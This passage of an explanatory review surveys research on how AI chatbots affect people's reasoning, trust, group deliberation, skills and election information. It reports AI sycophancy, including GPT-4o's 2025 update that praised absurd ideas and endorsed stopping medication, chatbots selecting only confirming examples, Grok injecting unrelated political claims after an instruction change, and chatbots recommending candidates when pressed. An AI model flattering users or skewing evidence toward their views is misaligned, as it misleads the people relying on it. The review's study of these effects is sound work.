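Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this could mislead even a perfectly rational person without a single false statement. Such a person revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

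p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is a new piece of evidence. Under the rule, a hypothesis gains support when it made the evidence likely. If the evidence is a fair sample of the world, the person gradually approaches the truth. But if the AI picks examples because they fit the person's current guess, and the person mistakes them for a fair sample, the person will grow more confident in the guess whether or not it is true. Across a large group of people with different guesses, the mix of beliefs stays the same on average, while each person becomes surer of their own.

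Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two", the sequence 8-10-12 can't expose the mistake because it fits both the guess and the real rule, while 2-8-14 can because it fits only the real rule.

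With ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% of people found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. With random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 57 points. An AI told to confirm people's guesses did about as badly as the ordinary one (8.4%). An AI told to praise people's thinking did no worse (11.8%), so the harm seems to have come from the AI's choice of examples rather than from flattery.

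*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) covered a much wider range of decisions and got a more reassuring result. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market or deciding whether to support a public policy. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations moved people away from their leanings, and the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Accuracy also improved slightly on tasks with a right answer.

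A more sycophantic version of the AI weakened this effect, but still didn't push people further apart than having no AI. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary AI to drive choices apart.

The two results are compatible. An AI that gives 16 arguments for someone's view and 10 against it is biased, but the 10 may include some the person hadn't considered. In the number puzzle, people got one example at a time, and an example that fitted their guess gave them no reason to doubt it. Sycophancy is probably most harmful when it leaves out contrary evidence altogether.

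Sycophancy may also do more harm when people ask about their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people talk to an AI about a real conflict from their past. Those whose AI took their side felt about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose AI didn't. The experiment compared two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off without AI. Participants preferred the sycophantic version, whereas those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable. A political argument can resemble either situation, depending on how personally someone takes it.

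### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

People might protect themselves by learning which assistants to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received an AI's advice on five of them. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time for some students and the wrong one every time for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt about 95% sure of. Half the students were told the correct answer after each question.

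Among students who talked with the AI and received this feedback, 67% of those with the reliable AI gave up their correct final answer, compared with 21% of those whose AI had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, students felt unsure about the final question, and without feedback, 89% of them adopted the answer of an AI that had been wrong all four times before.

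The students were somewhat sensitive to bad arguments. In the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with students who got no feedback on the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting a false argument didn't make them more suspicious of the AI the next time.

The 67% isn't clearly a failure of judgement, because the reliable AI had just corrected these students on two questions they had felt sure about, and it is reasonable to listen to an adviser with that record. The danger is that whoever controls an assistant can exploit the trust it earns by being accurate.

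Feedback therefore matters a great deal, and people get very little of it on political questions. Economists may argue for years about whether a tax cut raised growth, while a teacher can mark a physics answer in seconds.

### Using AI to improve group discussion

The optimistic case also has experimental support. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, much as a ranked-choice election does, and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to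 draft new statements and selects a winner again.

In trials with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional. Participants' views also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people only exchanged opinions. The revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority.

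An AI can evidently find wording that a divided group will accept, which would be useful in a citizens' assembly. But a group can agree on something false, so agreement doesn't show that people reasoned well. The AI also reconciled the opinions for them, so we can't tell from the trial whether they became better at doing this themselves.

In an experiment from October 2026, described in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a neutral chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Some answered similar questions in writing, and others watched an unrelated video. The groups then held their discussions without the chatbot.

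Groups that used the chatbot scored on average 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that watched the video on a standard index of discussion quality, which gives higher scores for offering reasons and respecting counterarguments. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The written exercise had no detectable effect. The chatbot's benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed.

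This gain in unaided performance suggests that an AI can prepare people to reason with one another. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers used the same language model as the chatbot and as the judge of the discussions. The model may have given higher scores to the style of talk it had just encouraged, although the researchers checked some of its scores against human ratings. Most differences in attitude, such as greater understanding of the other side, had faded by the end of the discussion.

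Another way to help people judge for themselves is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the AIs could read but the judges couldn't. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. In an earlier study with human debaters, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Hearing the opposing argument might therefore have helped the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

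But Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer such questions. In the successful debates, judges could also see verified quotations from a text that settled the matter, and many political disputes have no such text.

### Short sessions and narrow tasks

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and even the Turkish trial had only four sessions. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the loss they measured might have disappeared by the next morning. It might also grow over time, if each copied answer makes copying the next one more tempting. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed a lasting loss, but that trial did not test the effects of years of daily use.

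The tasks were also narrow. People may put less effort into fractions when a correct answer earns them nothing than into a decision that affects their rent or their child's school. Citizens also need skills that number puzzles don't measure, such as noticing that a minister has avoided a question, working out which office is responsible for a failure, and persuading neighbours to do something about it. The group discussions came closest to testing these skills, but each was a single conversation among three strangers.

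None of these experiments followed people for years to see whether AI changed how well they did such things. A randomised trial that long would be very hard to run, because the control group would have to avoid AI while schools, employers and search engines were building it in.

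## What has been observed in elections, work and everyday use

Experiments last minutes or weeks, and participants usually know they are being studied. Observational studies can follow millions of people for years as they use AI for their own purposes or ignore it. But they rarely establish cause and effect, because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't, and schools, workplaces and campaigns keep changing for other reasons.

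### Fakes and campaign texts

Before the 2024 elections, most American adults feared that AI would spread more false information, according to a poll described in Quartz's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections*. In January 2024, a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice in phone calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

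Researchers who looked back on the year found few cases like it. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. Most of the deceptive fakes would have cost little to make without AI. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI fakes had changed the American result, but warned that there was little data on how they affect voters.

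Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that the internet already held more false stories than anyone could read, and most people ignored them, so producing more would change little. The experience of 2024 fits this argument, which is about fakes that strangers push at people. It doesn't cover a voter who asks a chatbot a question and believes the answer.

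Many later fakes also look fairly harmless. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied 112 items that the British charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 66 had little or no potential for harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them, and that the other 46 could have contributed to harms such as fraud or riots. These are judgements about potential harm, not counts of actual harm, and Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112.

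In the American midterms of November 2026, some campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but used it as another way to make voters feel that someone was listening. Once a campaign has loaded it with approved material, the chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

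This is a close real-world counterpart to the persuasion experiments, but campaigns can count replies far more easily than changed votes.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Other voters went to chatbots themselves. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* describes a July New York Times report on people who photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot to help fill them out. Estimates of how many people consulted AI depend on what the survey asks. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll published the same month found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

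*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which researchers put common Google searches about 63 close races to seven AI products. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained wrong or outdated information, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. When asked in Spanish, 32% of voting questions got no usable answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

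*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American public broadcaster NPR, includes the companies' replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results from the ordinary web version. OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pressed.

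The error rate a typical voter encountered may have been lower than 13.9%, because the test included every product regardless of how many people use it, and ChatGPT has far more users than Claude. Other tests gave worse results. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found basic errors at rates of up to 48%.

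Error rates also mean little unless we know what voters would have done otherwise, as Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an internet search over AI, but the tools had since become more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. A specialist told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did that well with a search engine.

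Most people who ask chatbots about elections seem to want information more than instructions on how to vote. In a week before the midterms, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). On Election Day, the share concerning elections or voting was more than 5%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often have little news coverage and no party label to guide them in those contests, so a chatbot's advice could have more influence there than in a presidential election. Anthropic's figures cover only its own users and don't show how anyone voted.

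### Skills at work and in study

The best-known evidence of deskilling at work comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

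The doctors may have grown used to relying on the AI to find adenomas. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so a change in the patients or the workload may be the cause instead. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced, which is a reason to suspect that something else changed as well.

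*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform, to compare two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem requires reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI to avoid the work, they would start spending less time on word problems than on graph problems.

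Over eleven quarters following ChatGPT's release in late 2022, relative time on word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school pupils and 9% among middle-school pupils. It did not detectably change among fifth-graders, who are about ten. In separate data from college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems when they took the test unsupervised, but not when supervised.

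Students also seem to have learned less. In supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a student's chance of getting it right from 60% to about 53%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to just under 60%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI during the test.

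Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and their study times and test results come from different groups of students. They argue that no other explanation they can identify predicts the whole pattern, including a fall in supervised scores alongside a rise in unsupervised ones. But pandemic school closures could have lowered supervised scores by leaving later students weaker at word problems in particular, while AI use raised unsupervised scores. Still, the results agree with those of the randomised trials, which makes AI a more likely cause than it would be on the ALEKS data alone.

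Most of the evidence on office workers comes from their own accounts of their thinking, which may be inaccurate. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. The survey can't show whether trust in AI made people think less or whether they trusted it with easy tasks.

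Other workers appear to have learned from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved most. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before its introduction.

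The company did not introduce the assistant at random, and breakdowns were rare, so the estimate of what agents retained is uncertain. Speed is also only part of doing the job well. Still, the study tested unaided performance at work, and its result was the opposite of the colonoscopy study's. This may be because the assistant had learned from the company's best agents, and newcomers saw its suggestions while still running the conversation themselves, whereas a student who pastes in a homework problem can skip the work altogether.

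### Who controls the answers

A company can change a chatbot's behaviour for all its users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it became extremely sycophantic. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. It released the new version after users in a small trial liked it, although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

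About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, though the episode doesn't show how many of them changed their minds. The flattery was easy to notice, but a slight tilt towards one political party would be harder to spot, since users see only their own conversations. It is somewhat reassuring that covert persuasion on one policy had little effect in Kalla's eight-week experiment.

Researchers and politicians already dispute whether chatbots have a political tilt. In tests by Forum AI, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts in a left-leaning way, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, leaned right, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that popular chatbots favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for. But results can change with the wording of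 the questions, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Researchers told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias, but that voters should be wary of treating AI as neutral.

In China, the state sets limits on what chatbots can say. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings when foreign journalists asked about them. China censored books and websites long before chatbots existed, but its censorship could become more effective as people get more of their information from AI. People outside China can avoid some of this censorship because DeepSeek publishes its models for others to modify. The American company Perplexity retrained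 one to answer questions that the original refused.

Social platforms also use AI to check facts. On Musk's platform X, users can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post and ask whether it is true. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.7 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity over eight months of 2025. When both bots checked the same post, they agreed only about half the time. xAI can also change what Grok tells people. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. X has since allowed AI to draft Community Notes, the corrections that appear under posts, but it publishes a note only if users who normally disagree rate it helpful.

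Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. In August 2025 a US federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one for violating free speech and the other for conflicting with a federal law that protects platforms.

### What the public and experts fear

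Public surveys can measure how much people worry about AI, but not whether it has harmed their thinking. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 53% of American adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better. They may be wrong, as the pupils in the Turkish trial were about their own learning. Surveys are better evidence of trust, because trust is an attitude. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI.

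Expert surveys also collect judgements, though better-informed ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The experts ranked false or misleading information among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, they gave it a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. Because a catastrophe could also mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, this figure isn't a forecast of democratic collapse.

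When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 21.6% included the loss of consensus reality, in which personalised falsehoods leave people without shared facts. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th in severity. All the experts chose concerns, but they rated severity only for risks in their own field, so those who know most about overreliance may be less alarmed by it than the others.

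Another possibility is that the severity scale did not capture what worried the panelists. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its thresholds may be easier to picture for an attack than for a slow social change. Gradual disempowerment would be such a change. The researchers also note that the panelists were AI risk specialists with no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than experts in general.
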